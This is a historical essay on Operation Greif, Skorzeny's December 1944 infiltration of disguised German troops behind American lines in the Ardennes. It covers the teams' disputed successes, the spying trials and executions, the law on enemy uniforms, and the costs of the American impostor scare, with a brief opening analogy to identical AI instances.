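# Operation Greif and the cost of suspecting impostors, in armies and among identical AI instances

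## The Ardennes offensive and the plan for Operation Greif

Operation Greif was a German operation of December 1944 in which soldiers in American uniform drove American jeeps behind the Allied lines in Belgium. It was part of the Ardennes offensive, the last large German attack in the west, better known in English as the Battle of the Bulge. Its commander was Otto Skorzeny, an officer of the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the Nazi SS. The operation captured none of the bridges Hitler wanted, and only a few dozen disguised men crossed the lines. People remember it mostly for the American reaction. Troops in the Ardennes and well behind it began to doubt whether the men in front of them were Americans, and the resulting checks caused delays and some deaths. The same doubt can arise in any group whose members look alike and rely on one another, including many running copies of one AI model.

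### The front and the river

By the autumn of 1944 the Allied armies had pushed the Germans back from Normandy to their own western border. Jarkowsky (1994), in *German Special Operations in the 1944 Ardennes Offensive*, puts German losses between June and August alone at no fewer than 1.2 million dead, wounded and missing. But the Allies were close to outrunning their supplies, and by early December both sides had settled in for the winter. The quietest part of the line was the Ardennes, a region of steep wooded hills and few good roads in Belgium and Luxembourg. The Germans sent worn-out troops there to rest and the Americans sent new ones to gain experience, so relatively few men held a very long front.

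Hitler had told his generals as early as 16 September that he would attack in the Ardennes, with the Belgian port of Antwerp as the objective. Reaching Antwerp would separate the British and American armies and, he hoped, set their governments against each other. In Jarkowsky's view, he wanted time for new weapons and a negotiated peace in the west, so that Germany could then turn its full strength on the Soviet Union. The plan called for fog and low cloud, which would keep the much stronger Allied air forces on the ground.

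The German plan depended on reaching Antwerp before the Allies could react, but the river Meuse lay across the route, about 75 miles behind the American front, and was too deep to ford. If the Americans blew up the bridges, the German tanks would have to stop at the bank while Allied reinforcements gathered on the other side. Mark Calhoun likewise notes in *Operation Greif* (National WWII Museum, 2023) that without at least one intact bridge, the Germans would lose the advantage of surprise at the river. Ordinary troops would probably arrive too late to prevent the demolition, so the Germans needed men at the bridges before the defenders knew they were in danger.

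### Hitler's order to Skorzeny

Skorzeny had made his name by rescuing Mussolini in 1943, and he had just kidnapped the son of Hungary's ruler to keep that country in the war. Hitler summoned him on 21 or 22 October 1944 (accounts differ) and gave him two tasks. The main one was to go ahead of the army in British and American uniforms and seize one or more Meuse bridges between Liège and Namur. The other was to cause confusion. In Skorzeny's memoirs, which Jarkowsky quotes, Hitler says that small detachments in enemy uniform could give false orders, upset communications and send troops the wrong way. Hitler added that the Americans had used German uniforms in the same way at Aachen that month. He wanted everything ready by 2 December.

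Skorzeny explained the bridge plan to an American interrogator in August 1945. The European Center of Military History (EUCMH), a website that reproduces wartime army papers, published the conversation as *Interview with SS-Obersturmbannführer (Lt Col) Otto Skorzeny* (2025). A new unit, Panzer Brigade 150, would follow close behind the leading German divisions, which would reach the Hohes Venn, a ridge about halfway to the Meuse, on the first day. That night the brigade would slip past them in three groups on parallel side roads and reach the river six hours later. It would take at least two of the bridges at Amay, Huy and Andenne and hold them until the tanks arrived. The US Army's review of Skorzeny's later trial, in EUCMH's *United States v. Otto Skorzeny* (2022), lists Engis instead of Andenne.

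The brigade had no artillery and needed to avoid fighting on the way. The plan therefore assumed that ordinary infantry would break through the American line on the first day and that the Americans would be retreating in disorder, so that one more column of olive-drab vehicles heading west would attract no attention. Jarkowsky blames the failure of the bridge plan on this assumption.

### What Skorzeny asked for and what he got

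Skorzeny had five or six weeks to prepare. He asked for 3,300 men and a long list of captured American equipment, and the high command promised him unlimited support. Jarkowsky's figures for the main items show how much of that support Skorzeny received.

| | Requested | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,300 | about 2,500 |
| Tanks | 15 | 2 American Shermans, both soon broken down; 5 German Panthers in disguise |
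| Self-propelled guns | 20 | 5 German assault guns |
| Armoured cars | 20 | 4 American scout cars, 6 German |
| Jeeps | 100 | fewer than 34 by 21 November |
| Trucks | 120 | 15 by 21 November |

After the war, Skorzeny said the brigade had 3,000 men, though the units he listed add up to about 2,700, not counting staffs. Hugh Cole, the US Army's official historian, gives about 2,000 in the chapter that the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces as *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*. Counts of the tanks vary more, and the highest is Calhoun's, at about 70. Panzerworld, a website on German armour, also gives the much lower count of five Panthers and five assault guns, which fits better with the brigade's complaints at the time.

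Workshops welded steel plates onto the Panthers to make them look like an American tank destroyer, and painted white stars on everything. Skorzeny thought the disguised tanks could fool only very young American troops, at night and from far away. The clothing was worse. The first delivery was parts of British uniforms, and the next was overcoats, which were useless because American soldiers at the front wore short field jackets. When field jackets finally arrived, they had the triangle that marked prisoners of war, and Skorzeny sent them back. According to Panzerworld, German soldiers who owned captured American winter clothing tended to keep it because it was better than their own.

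The most serious shortage was of men who spoke good English. Examiners sorted the volunteers by ability. Ten, most of them sailors, spoke English perfectly and knew some American slang. Another thirty to forty spoke it perfectly but knew no slang, 120 to 150 spoke it fairly well, and about 200 remembered some from school. The rest could say little more than "yes". Skorzeny remarked that they might have to join the fleeing Americans and pretend to be too shaken to speak.

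So Skorzeny gave up on disguising the whole brigade. He reduced its size and gave most of it German weapons and German vehicles painted to look American. He put the 150 best English speakers in a small unit, called the Stielau company after its commander, and gave it nearly all the genuine American equipment.

### The Stielau company

Skorzeny described three kinds of team. Reconnaissance teams of three or four men were to scout both sides of the Meuse, report troop movements by radio, pass false orders to any unit they met, turn road signs round and mark safe roads as mined. Demolition teams of five or six were to blow up bridges and stores of ammunition and fuel. Lead teams, also of three or four, were to work just in front of the attacking divisions, cutting telephone wires, wrecking radio stations and giving false commands. In EUCMH's *Prisoner of War Interrogation Report, #17* (2022),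 three of his men captured on 18 December described engineer, communications-sabotage and radio teams with roughly the same duties, all of four men, with about thirty jeeps in total.

According to the trial review, a four-man team had a leader, a driver, a rifleman and a "speaker", the one with the best English. The other three were supposed to keep quiet if they could. Manfred Pernass, one of the captured men, never took the language test, apparently because his superiors wanted him only as a driver.

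The company trained at Grafenwöhr in Bavaria and then at a neighbouring camp. The men studied American slang, drill and badges of rank, watched American films, and learned to drive jeeps and fire American weapons. Some spent time in prisoner-of-war camps to listen to real Americans. Wilhelm Schmidt, another of the three captured men, spent three weeks in camps at Küstrin and Limburg, which together held about 3,000 American prisoners. Each man received an American name and a rank that depended on how well he spoke English. Lance-corporal Rolf Meyer became Second Lieutenant Charlie Holtman, while a German lieutenant with weaker English became a corporal.

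The paperwork was thorough. The trial review lists identity cards, pay books, driving licences, vehicle trip tickets, cards for the army shop and even vaccination records. But Skorzeny admitted that the company contained no trained spies or saboteurs and that a few weeks was hardly enough to train any. Secrecy made the lack of training worse, because until about 10 December even his group commanders believed that they were preparing to help cut off an American attack near Aachen. Skorzeny let rumours about the unit's task spread as cover for the real plan. One was that the unit would capture General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. Skorzeny denied that he ever had such a task, and Cole found no evidence of one in the plan.

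### The call for English speakers

Skorzeny could find English speakers only by asking for them, and the request exposed the unit. On 25 October, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, issued a written call for volunteers, which the western headquarters passed on shortly after midnight. The call was classified secret, but in it Keitel ordered commanders to announce it to all troops at once. He wanted men for a special force of about two battalions, for reconnaissance and special operations in the west. They had to be fit, fully trained to fight alone, and able to speak English, including the American dialect and military terms. They were to report by 10 November to Skorzeny's base at Friedenthal, near Berlin. The Dutch website oorlogsslachtoffers.nl has a translation of the call.

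The Germans sent the order to every unit on an active front, and the Americans learned of it. EUCMH reproduces the account in the history of the US Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC), the army's spy-catching branch. In mid-November a German prisoner said that he had seen a secret order sending all English speakers and all captured American uniforms to Osnabrück. Two documents captured at about the same time confirmed everything he said except the place. One was a letter in which a German corps headquarters told one of its parachute regiments that the destination was Friedenthal and that the new units would use captured clothing, weapons and vehicles.

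The intelligence staff of First Army, which held part of the Ardennes, warned that such infiltrators were an obvious danger. Higher staffs doubted that Germany could raise a force of that size and kind. They were partly right, since the brigade had 2,500 men but never came near the disguised formation that Hitler had imagined. On the eve of the attack, the Americans had good evidence that the Germans were gathering two battalions of English speakers, but the captured papers could not have shown them that only perhaps 150 of these men could hold a conversation in English. They also did not know the date or the target. On 16 December, the first day of the offensive, they captured an order that described the disguises and removed any doubt that the unit was real.

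### Friction, and two ways of losing time

In *On War* (Book I, chapter 7), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) wrote that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Small difficulties accumulate and slow an army down even when nothing in particular has gone wrong. He called the result friction, his general term for the gap between real war and war on paper.

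Clausewitz gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before the end of the day, four or five leagues on a good road with hired horses. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road is poor and night falls, and he is glad to reach the next stop and a miserable bed. Each setback is minor, but an army is more exposed to them than a traveller because it consists of individuals, and the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz compares action in war to walking in water, where the most natural movement becomes hard to do well.

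The German offensive ran into delays within hours. Joachim Peiper, whose tank column was to head for the Meuse at Huy, had shown in a test run on 11 December that a single tank could cover 50 miles in a night. According to Cole, his column spent the day waiting on the roads on 16 December because the infantry had failed to open a gap, the engineers were late in repairing a bridge, and a regiment of horse-drawn artillery had blocked the way to it. Peiper's advance guard did not reach the village of Losheim, practically still at the start line, until 7:30 that evening.

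Chance produced most of that, but an enemy can add to friction on purpose. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, the short chapter that follows, Clausewitz counts information, along with danger and bodily effort, among the things that make war a resistant medium. An enemy in disguise attacks information directly, and he can slow an army in two ways. He can do damage himself by cutting wires, blowing up bridges, or sending a regiment down the wrong road. He also makes the army spend effort guarding against him, as it halts traffic at checkpoints, takes men from other work to stand guard, and holds genuine soldiers under arrest while somebody confirms their stories.

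The damage infiltrators do depends on how many get through and how good they are, while the losses from guarding against them depend mainly on the size and activity of the defending army. If a thousand trucks lose three minutes apiece at each of five checkpoints, they lose 250 hours in total, whether there are thirty false jeeps on the roads or none. These losses can also begin before the enemy has done anything and continue after he has left.

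Skorzeny recalled that Hitler wanted the disguised men to cause damage and confusion by giving false orders and disrupting communications. In his account, Hitler said nothing about the trouble Americans might cause one another by looking for them. Guarding against impostors took up American soldiers' time even before the offensive began. On 5 December, eleven days before the first of Skorzeny's jeeps set out, the US 29th Infantry Division held an alert specifically against Germans in American uniform and repeatedly checked its own men. For some time afterwards, its troops detained any uniformed straggler they found in their area. The CIC historians call this prudent, and given the captured papers it probably was.

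## What the disguised teams did and how the law judged them

### Crossing the lines

Most information about the Stielau company's raids comes from Skorzeny. In the August 1945 interrogation that the European Center of Military History reproduces, he said that 44 men passed through the American lines. He listed four reconnaissance teams, two demolition teams and three lead teams, and added that three more teams went with the groups of Panzer Brigade 150. Jarkowsky counts only the first nine teams and assigns all 44 men to them. Those nine teams would have had 31 to 40 men in total by Skorzeny's figures for each type of team. Either some teams were larger than he said, or the 44 include men who travelled with the brigade.

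Skorzeny did not know how many of the nine teams had done their work. In his memoirs he guessed that six to eight had really got behind enemy lines. The Americans had certainly caught two, and he believed the clear reports of five others. The reports of the last two sounded exaggerated to him. He suspected that some young soldiers had lost their nerve at the front and were ashamed to admit it.

The teams set out wearing German parachute jackets over their American uniforms. *United States v. Otto Skorzeny et al.* (1948), the army's review of the trial by the Deputy Judge Advocate's Office, reports that the men left their German uniforms in bags at a forester's house and had orders to keep the jackets on until they reached enemy territory. Some jeeps followed an attacking tank column until it met resistance, then drove round the fighting on side roads. Others took forest tracks or crossed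 at night. Skorzeny said this was very easy during the confusion of the first days.

Heinz Rohde, a sergeant in one of the reconnaissance teams, remembered it as difficult. In a post-war interview that Jarkowsky quotes, he said the driver struggled out of his jacket without stopping while the man beside him tried to steer. They passed some Americans dragging an anti-tank gun into position and ignored a sergeant who shouted at them to join in. Then a very tall military policeman stepped into the road and waved them onto a side road because shells were falling ahead.

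### Which stories hold up

American evidence supports only a few of the teams' claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the Meuse bridge at Huy | Post-war German accounts | German testimony alone |
| Sent the 16th Infantry Regiment to the wrong town | An American historian's account | Confirmed from the American side |
| Sent a regiment of the 84th Infantry Division down the wrong road | American note of the wrong turn; German claim of responsibility | Wrong turn confirmed, German part doubtful |
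| Cut a major telephone cable | Skorzeny's memoirs and a later writer | German testimony alone |
| Talked American troops out of Poteau | Skorzeny's memoirs | Doubtful |
| Disabled the explosives on the bridge at Stavelot | Sightings of "strange" soldiers | Doubtful |
| Found Malmedy almost undefended | The team leader's report | German testimony, consistent with American accounts |

The trip to Huy was the most ambitious of these. In the German account, the team joined a retreating American convoy, passed several checkpoints and reached the town on the evening of 16 December. The men reported by radio that only a few sentries were guarding the bridge, watched through the night, and asked to leave on the 17th because searchlights had begun to sweep the river banks. On the way back they tore up telephone cables and removed unit signposts.

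Jarkowsky puts Huy almost 75 miles behind the lines in one chapter and over 100 miles in another. The lower figure is more accurate. Cole measures the road from the German start line to the Meuse at 75 to 95 miles, in the chapter that appears as the Sons of Liberty Museum's *The 1st SS Panzer Division's Dash Westward, and Operation Greif*. About 50 of those miles lay between Ligneuville and Huy.

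The date is harder to accept. Rohde said he crossed the front behind a tank, in the sector of the 12th SS Panzer Division. But the German armoured divisions spent 16 December waiting behind their infantry, and according to Cole, the 12th SS was still held up at the front on the afternoon of the 17th. Rohde may have followed some other armoured vehicle or misremembered the day. A team could well have reached Huy on the 17th, when the front had begun to break.

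The disguised teams' best-supported success was sending an American regiment the wrong way. On 17 December the 16th Infantry Regiment, part of the 1st Infantry Division, was driving south to strengthen the front at Waimes. Germans posing as military police at the Mont Rigi road junction had changed the signs, and they sent the whole regiment to Malmedy, a few miles away. It reached its positions late that day. When real military police arrived, the Germans fled in their jeep with one man still standing on the front bumper. Jarkowsky calls the misrouting certain, though his source is the American historian Charles MacDonald, not the regiment's own papers. The location is slightly odd, because German paratroopers were to gather beside Mont Rigi that morning and the German command had drawn a boundary to keep Skorzeny's men away from them.

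In a separate incident, Skorzeny told his interrogator, one team claimed to have misdirected an entire regiment, though he could not be sure of it. German radio monitors had heard the Americans searching for a regiment for two or three days. According to a note in the European Center of Military History's transcript, a military policeman sent a regiment of the 84th Infantry Division down the wrong road, and nobody could trace an American policeman who had stood at that junction. Two regiments from different divisions therefore went astray. Germans probably caused the other error, but the untraced policeman is weak evidence that they caused this one, since finding any particular man afterwards must have been difficult.

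In a third version, a team leader at Huy named Fritz Bussinger sent an armoured column bound for Marche on a long detour. This may be the same incident as the 84th Division story. In 1945 Skorzeny spoke of only one lost regiment, and in his memoirs he used the intercepted radio messages to support the Huy story. Jarkowsky treats the two stories as separate successes and credits the 84th Division's wrong turn to another team, led by Wilhelm Giel near Liège.

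Skorzeny wrote in his memoirs that a demolition team cut the telephone cable in several places, but his 1945 list does not include it. Charles Whiting, a later writer, identified the cable as the line between First Army and its superior headquarters, 12th Army Group, and said it was dead for several hours. The National WWII Museum repeats this as fact. A dead line in the first days of an offensive would not prove sabotage, since bombardment also breaks telephone lines.

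The 1945 list also omits Poteau. Reportedly, an American officer with two companies asked a passing team for news, heard that Germans had already gone round the village on both sides, and withdrew. Jarkowsky could not confirm this, and the American accounts he consulted mention only a cavalry squadron there. At Stavelot, Belgian soldiers and American engineers noticed two suspicious men near the bridge on 17 December, and the explosives failed the next morning as German tanks approached. Cole's simpler explanation is that the attack surprised the defenders and they did not destroy the bridge in time.

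Some of the teams' information was true but of little use. Skorzeny valued a report that the Americans had abandoned their airfields east of the Meuse, but his interrogator noted that the Ardennes had few or no airfields there. Another team found a munitions depot at Liège, one of the largest American supply centres in Europe. Hills and bad weather blocked the radio signals to Skorzeny's headquarters, so he heard much of the news only when the men returned.

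### Why the brigade never tried for the bridges

By the evening of 16 December the leading German divisions had gained about five kilometres and were still some twenty short of the Hohes Venn, where Panzer Brigade 150 was to overtake them. The brigade's three groups were stuck in traffic behind them under American shellfire. Willi Hardieck, who commanded one of the groups, died in a minefield. Skorzeny walked about ten kilometres past stationary vehicles to see the situation at Losheim. He considered cancelling the operation, then decided to wait one more day.

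On the 17th Peiper's tanks found a gap and reached Stavelot at dusk, 42 miles from the Meuse. The only combat troops in the town were a squad of American engineers, but Peiper stopped for the night, and Cole says nobody will ever know why. This was the closest the offensive came to the open road that Skorzeny had planned for, but the brigade could not use it. Jarkowsky puts the group assigned to Peiper about ten kilometres behind him, in a traffic jam thirty kilometres long. According to the Deputy Judge Advocate's Office, that group was still in Lanzerath, close to the original front, on the morning of the 19th. Peiper had no authority to call it forward. He said after the war that Skorzeny's men might as well have stayed at home.

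Skorzeny abandoned the bridge mission on the evening of the 17th, according to Jarkowsky, or on the 18th, according to the trial review. The brigade's disguise played no part in the decision. Skorzeny offered his men to the army as ordinary troops, and I SS Panzer Corps told him to take Malmedy so that the Americans could not counterattack through it.

Skorzeny had no artillery and hoped to surprise the defenders of Malmedy. The leader of one of his disguised teams, an elderly naval officer named Philipp von Behr, had driven into the town by mistake on 17 December and reported on the 19th that he had seen no serious defences. By the time Skorzeny attacked, at three in the morning on 21 December, an American infantry regiment and a tank destroyer unit had joined the engineers there.

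The disguised tanks led the way. They may have fooled an outpost or two in the dark, but the Americans were expecting an attack, and both German columns hit mines. Some men fought their way into Malmedy before thousands of American shells stopped the assault. A shell wounded Skorzeny. The brigade held the hills south of the town for another week, left the front on 28 or 29 December and disbanded in January.

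### How many men were lost

Skorzeny said that all but eight of the 44 infiltrators returned, and Jarkowsky can account for those eight. The Americans captured three men at Aywaille (Günther Billing, Wilhelm Schmidt and Manfred Pernass) and a team of four under Lieutenant Günther Schulz near the Meuse. On 18 December an American unit shot an officer dead as his team tried to race past in a jeep. His three companions reached Peiper's troops on Christmas Eve.

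Mark Calhoun's article for the National WWII Museum gives a much worse result, in which American troops killed or captured most of the commandos and only one team came back. He cites no source. Behr returned to report on Malmedy and later stood trial beside Skorzeny, and Rohde described his own team's return from Huy, so at least two teams got back. Skorzeny's figure is more believable, even though he had some interest in making the mission look successful.

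The executions covered a wider group of men. First Army shot three Germans on 23 December, three on 26 December, seven on 30 December and three on 13 January 1945. Ninth Army shot Schulz in June, for a total of 17. Jarkowsky gives a total of 18 but doesn't list them. If only seven of Skorzeny's 44 fell into American hands, at least ten of the men executed must have come from elsewhere. After the war, Skorzeny claimed that most of the dead had taken part in local operations that had nothing to do with him.

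Some of them may still have belonged to the Stielau company. Skorzeny said that its scouts wore German uniform after 19 December, but according to Jarkowsky, the Sixth Panzer Army kept sending the company's teams on similar secret missions into January. Other German units formed their own scouting parties with captured jackets and jeeps, and many ordinary soldiers wore American coats just to keep warm.

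Skorzeny put the whole brigade's losses at about 450 dead, wounded and missing, out of 3,000 men. These losses had little to do with infiltration. American artillery caused most of them, and many occurred around Malmedy.

### What the law allowed in 1944

The governing rule, Article 23(f) of the regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907, prohibits "improper use" of the enemy's uniform but does not define "improper". Everyone agreed that soldiers could not fight in enemy uniform, because in combat each side must be able to tell friend from foe, but lawyers disagreed about what soldiers could do in it before the fighting began.

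The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Otto Skorzeny and Others* (1949) describes the dispute over using enemy uniforms to deceive. T. J. Lawrence thought that troops could wear them to approach an enemy position as long as they put on some distinguishing mark for the fight itself. J. A. Hall would even let them use the disguise to draw the enemy into battle. J. M. Spaight objected in 1911 that this made little sense, because the enemy had already been deceived by the time a soldier threw off the disguise. If it was wrong to deceive the enemy during a battle, he argued, it was equally wrong to deceive him up to the first shot. By the 1930s more writers were coming to think that any such use was illegal.

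The US Army's 1940 field manual allowed soldiers to wear enemy uniforms as a ruse but required them to discard the uniforms "before opening fire upon the enemy". Hitler gave Skorzeny much the same instruction in October 1944.

A soldier who obeyed this rule could still be shot as a spy. Under article 29, a spy is someone who secretly or under false pretences gathers information in the zone of operations, intending to pass it to his own side. A scout who crosses the lines in his own uniform is not a spy, and if caught he is a prisoner of war. Article 30 requires a trial before any punishment. Under article 31, a spy who gets back to his own army and is captured later cannot be punished for the earlier spying.

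### The trials at Henri-Chapelle and Dachau

A First Army military commission tried Billing, Schmidt and Pernass at Henri-Chapelle, Belgium, on 21 December and found them guilty of spying and of breaking the laws of war by wearing American uniform in the zone of operations. According to the National WWII Museum, a staff lawyer reviewed the case the next day, and General Courtney Hodges, First Army's commander, confirmed the sentences that afternoon. A firing squad shot the three men on the morning of the 23rd.

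The first charge accused the men of appearing in American uniform but not of fighting in it, and under the U.S. Army's own field manual, merely appearing in it was no crime. The spying charge was much stronger because their mission was to gather information, they wore a disguise to do it, and the Americans caught them before they could return.

Skorzeny went on trial at Dachau in August 1947 with nine other men. The prosecutors could not use the spying rule against him, so they accused the ten of entering combat in American uniform, "treacherously firing upon and killing" American soldiers, and taking uniforms and Red Cross parcels from prisoners of war. A further charge of murdering more than a hundred prisoners was dropped during the trial for lack of evidence.

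Witnesses had seen members of the brigade near the fighting, wearing American uniforms under German parachute jackets. Jarkowsky, by contrast, writes that the men were back in German uniform before the attack on Malmedy. The United Nations War Crimes Commission found only two pieces of evidence for the charge of fighting in disguise. The first was that an American lieutenant named O'Neill had fought Germans who were wearing American uniforms around 20 December, but the prisoners he took said they belonged to a different unit. The second was a statement by one of the accused, Wilhelm Kocherscheidt, who said that an American military police sergeant had walked up to him while he was scouting in American uniform. He fired several shots because he was afraid the sergeant would recognise him as a German.

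The accounts of that shooting differ. According to the Deputy Judge Advocate's Office, Kocherscheidt said he had killed an American soldier, but according to the commission's report, there was no proof that he had even hit the man. His lawyers argued that he was a spy who had returned safely and was therefore immune under article 31. The commission called this argument unsound because he was charged with fighting in disguise, not spying.

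The defence pointed out that Americans had worn German uniforms at Aachen. It also called Forest Yeo-Thomas, a British agent, who described how he and some fellow prisoners had escaped from the Germans in German uniform. The court acquitted all ten men.

The court never explained its decision, as the National Archives' *Records of United States Army War Crimes Trials* (1982) confirms. Writers often attribute to it a rule that soldiers may wear enemy uniform but may not fight in it. Calhoun, for instance, explains the verdict this way and gives Yeo-Thomas much of the credit. The rule comes from the American manuals and some of the textbooks. The judges may have accepted it, or they may have found the evidence too thin. The commission itself said that "no safe conclusion can be drawn" from the acquittal.

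The judges were also lenient about the clothing. Two of the accused had insisted that the commandant of the camp at Fürstenberg take jackets from American prisoners, some of whom tore or burned theirs first. The commission considered taking the jackets a clear breach of the Geneva Convention of 1929 and guessed that the judges thought it too minor to punish on its own.

### The rule since 1977

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is much stricter. Article 39(2) bans using enemy uniforms during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. The ICRC's *United States Military Court in Germany, Trial of Skorzeny and Others* includes a question for students about whether Skorzeny could have been acquitted under the protocol. His plan would at least have been much harder to call lawful, because driving to the Meuse bridges in disguise would have favoured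 a military operation even if nobody fired, and so would sending a regiment to the wrong town.

Article 39(3) leaves the older rules on spying as they were. A state does not break the article when it sends a scout in enemy uniform to count tanks, but the enemy may still put him on trial if they catch him. This exception would not cover the men who turned the road signs at Mont Rigi, though it would probably cover those who watched the bridge at Huy.

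The protocol binds only states that have ratified it, and the United States has not. The modern war crime is also narrower than the protocol's ban. Prosecutors must show that the accused misused the uniform "while engaged in an attack", according to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law. A commander who sent disguised men to misdirect traffic could therefore break the protocol without committing this crime.

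### What the death penalty added to the price

A convincing American disguise took a lot of work, and a German scout caught wearing one could be shot as a spy within days. Scouts caught in their own uniform went to a prison camp. If Skorzeny's figures are right, the Americans captured seven of the 44 infiltrators, or about one in six.

Germany lost the use of a captured man whatever the penalty, so the penalty mattered much more to the volunteers than to their commanders. According to the Deputy Judge Advocate's Office, Skorzeny told his officers and team leaders that they should not count on coming back, and that anyone could leave without prejudice. That offer was a risk, because the unit was short of good English speakers and anyone who withdrew would have been very hard to replace. The men also received vials of poison to use if captured.

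The executions came too late to deter the Operation Greif teams. The last team crossed the lines on 19 December, and the first firing squad was on 23 December. Until then, only the men's knowledge of the rule could have deterred them. The early executions did not end the practice either, since First Army kept putting Germans caught in American clothing on trial until the end of the month, though some of those later prisoners may have worn it only for warmth.

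The penalty could also make a check more dangerous for the man who carried it out, because a disguised soldier who expected to be shot had less reason to surrender. Kocherscheidt's lawyers said he fired at the American sergeant to save himself and his men, because he believed the sergeant had found him out.

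## How the alarm spread and what it cost the Allies

### The order on the dead officer

According to the CIC history on the EUCMH website, soldiers of the US 106th Infantry Division found the secret orders for Operation Greif on the body of a German officer early on 16 December. The orders were dated the previous day. The officer, from the 116th Panzer Division, should not have been carrying them, because the Germans were supposed to pass the instructions on only by word of mouth below division level. Jarkowsky instead says that the Americans captured the officer.

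The order explained how German troops could recognise the disguised men. The men would take off their helmets by day and signal with red and blue flashlights at night. They would also paint white dots on houses, trees and roads along their routes. First Army put a partial translation of the order in its Periodic Report, a widely distributed intelligence bulletin. By the end of the first day, American headquarters could warn all their units to expect two battalions of English-speaking Germans in American uniform.

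By Skorzeny's count, only 44 men crossed the lines in disguise, but from the first evening the Americans were looking for a force many times larger.

The warning also went to soldiers who had heard similar stories for months. Since August, individual Germans had been putting on parts of American uniforms and stealing jeeps, and the CIC had publicised the cases in lectures and bulletins. In late November the 83rd Infantry Division caught a four-man patrol sent to spend four days behind the lines tapping telephone wires. Callers claiming to be from American headquarters had twice tried to get information.

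In their estimate of 10 December, First Army's intelligence staff treated the captured call for English speakers as a sign of coming sabotage and attacks on Allied command posts, according to *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the supreme command. A plot against a senior commander would have fitted that estimate well.

### The prisoners and the Eisenhower rumour

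The first men of the Stielau company captured by the Americans were Billing, Schmidt and Pernass, whom a military policeman stopped at Aywaille because they did not know the password. Jarkowsky dates this to 17 December and EUCMH's CIC history dates it to the 18th. The later date is more likely, because the prisoners said they had crossed the front at Stoumont half an hour earlier, and on the 17th Peiper's tanks had got no further than Stavelot, several miles short of Stoumont. The three men confirmed that other teams were already behind the lines.

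The sources disagree about which prisoners started the Eisenhower scare. In Jarkowsky's account, the men from Aywaille told their interrogators that part of Skorzeny's mission was to reach Paris and capture the general, and Lieutenant Schulz's team later repeated the rumours from the training camp. The CIC historians do not mention Eisenhower in their summary of the first interrogation and attribute the story to Schulz. A military policeman and CIC agents had stopped his jeep near a Meuse bridge at 11:10 p.m. on 19 December. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *Interrogation Uncovers Rumored Assassination Plot (19 DEC 1944)* (2025), by the centre's historian Lori Stewart, combines the two versions. In her account, the first prisoners mentioned rumours of a plot, and Schulz supplied the details a day later. This is probably right, because a warning from the American command on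 23 December cites "two different SS sources".

Schulz said that Skorzeny would cross France with fifty or sixty men, most in American uniform and some dressed as captured German generals, and would kill Eisenhower and other senior officers at their headquarters. The party would meet French collaborators at the Café de la Paix or the Café de l'Epée in Paris. Schulz even named the men who would take part. But he had heard all this from Willi Hardieck, who had died in the minefield on the first day, so nobody could ask Hardieck where he had heard it.

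American intelligence thought Schulz's story confirmed the first one, and Stewart still describes it that way. But both teams had come from the same camp, where Skorzeny had let rumours about the unit's task spread freely, so two prisoners repeating the same rumour amounted to only one source. The interrogators could hardly have known this, and Skorzeny's reputation made the plot easy to believe. According to the CIC historians, counter-intelligence officers thought him capable of anything after the rescue of Mussolini. They also had good reason to act on weak evidence, since a few days of extra guards would do much less harm than the death of the supreme commander.

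Skorzeny always denied that there was a plot, though the closing part of EUCMH's CIC history remarks that "Perhaps he protested too much." Stewart suggests that a wound may have prevented Skorzeny from carrying it out, but also that the plot may have been only a rumour. She recalls that the *New York Times* called it a hoax in May 1945. The rumour is the better explanation, because Cole found no trace of a plot in the German plan and Skorzeny stayed at or near the front until a shell wounded him on 21 December.

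The prisoners therefore probably alarmed the Allies more than the teams that got home did. Much of the confusion Hitler had hoped for came from a captured document and what frightened men told their interrogators.

### Warnings and word of mouth

The 23 December warning, which Jarkowsky quotes, went to all units. It said that Skorzeny had led small groups through the lines in six vehicles, though he had in fact been wounded at Malmedy two days before. According to the warning, the men wore English uniforms, carried forged letters of recommendation and would ask to see Eisenhower, claiming to bring vital information from the front. They might change vehicles and clothes before reaching Paris, and might pass off a man in German uniform as their prisoner.

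The CIC had already told units to watch for staff cars, civilian cars and reconnaissance cars as well as jeeps, and for hidden capsules of acid. Together, the warnings covered men in American, British or German uniform in almost any kind of vehicle, so a guard who took them seriously could not rule out anybody on the road to Paris.

Word of mouth was faster than the official messages. Jarkowsky writes that within days soldiers along the entire front knew about German spies behind them. He gives no exact times, but Cole records how fast other news spread that week. On 17 December, Peiper's troops shot at least 86 American prisoners near Malmedy. An engineer patrol found the first survivors at about 2:30 that afternoon, and by late evening the story had reached the forward American divisions. News of disguised Germans could have travelled just as quickly.

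The massacre also gave sentries more reason to fear trusting the wrong man. Some American commanders said all SS troops should be shot on sight, and on 21 December the 328th Infantry Regiment issued an order to take no SS men or paratroopers prisoner. Cole found no evidence that American troops acted on such orders.

Some of the stories that went round were probably invented. In one, mechanics caught a German team that had brought its jeep in for repair. In another, an American soldier cornered by two impostors scolded them in German for interfering with his mission, walked away and came back with help. The CIC historians found no names, places or interrogation reports to support either story.

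Official numbers were still inflated months later. The Auckland Star's *Ardennes Offensive* (1945), a news agency report from May, gives figures from Colonel Sheen, head of counter-intelligence at Eisenhower's headquarters. Sheen said that Skorzeny had sent 150 spies through the lines, that the Allies had accounted for 125 of them in the first week, and that about 50 had been tried and executed. Only 17 executions are recorded.

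### Salvaged jackets and scattered parachutes

Germans who had nothing to do with Skorzeny seemed to confirm the alarm. To the Americans, any German soldier in a salvaged American coat or local German scout in a captured jeep looked like part of the same plan. Jarkowsky mentions one disguised German who died at a checkpoint near Dinant on Christmas Eve, five days after the last Operation Greif team had crossed the lines.

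The Germans also used paratroopers in Operation Stösser, their last parachute attack of the war. Colonel Friedrich von der Heydte had about 1,000 men and only a few days to prepare them. They did not try to pass as Americans. They were to land in the Hohes Venn, seize a crossroads on the Eupen–Malmedy road, and stop American reinforcements from driving south until the German tanks arrived.

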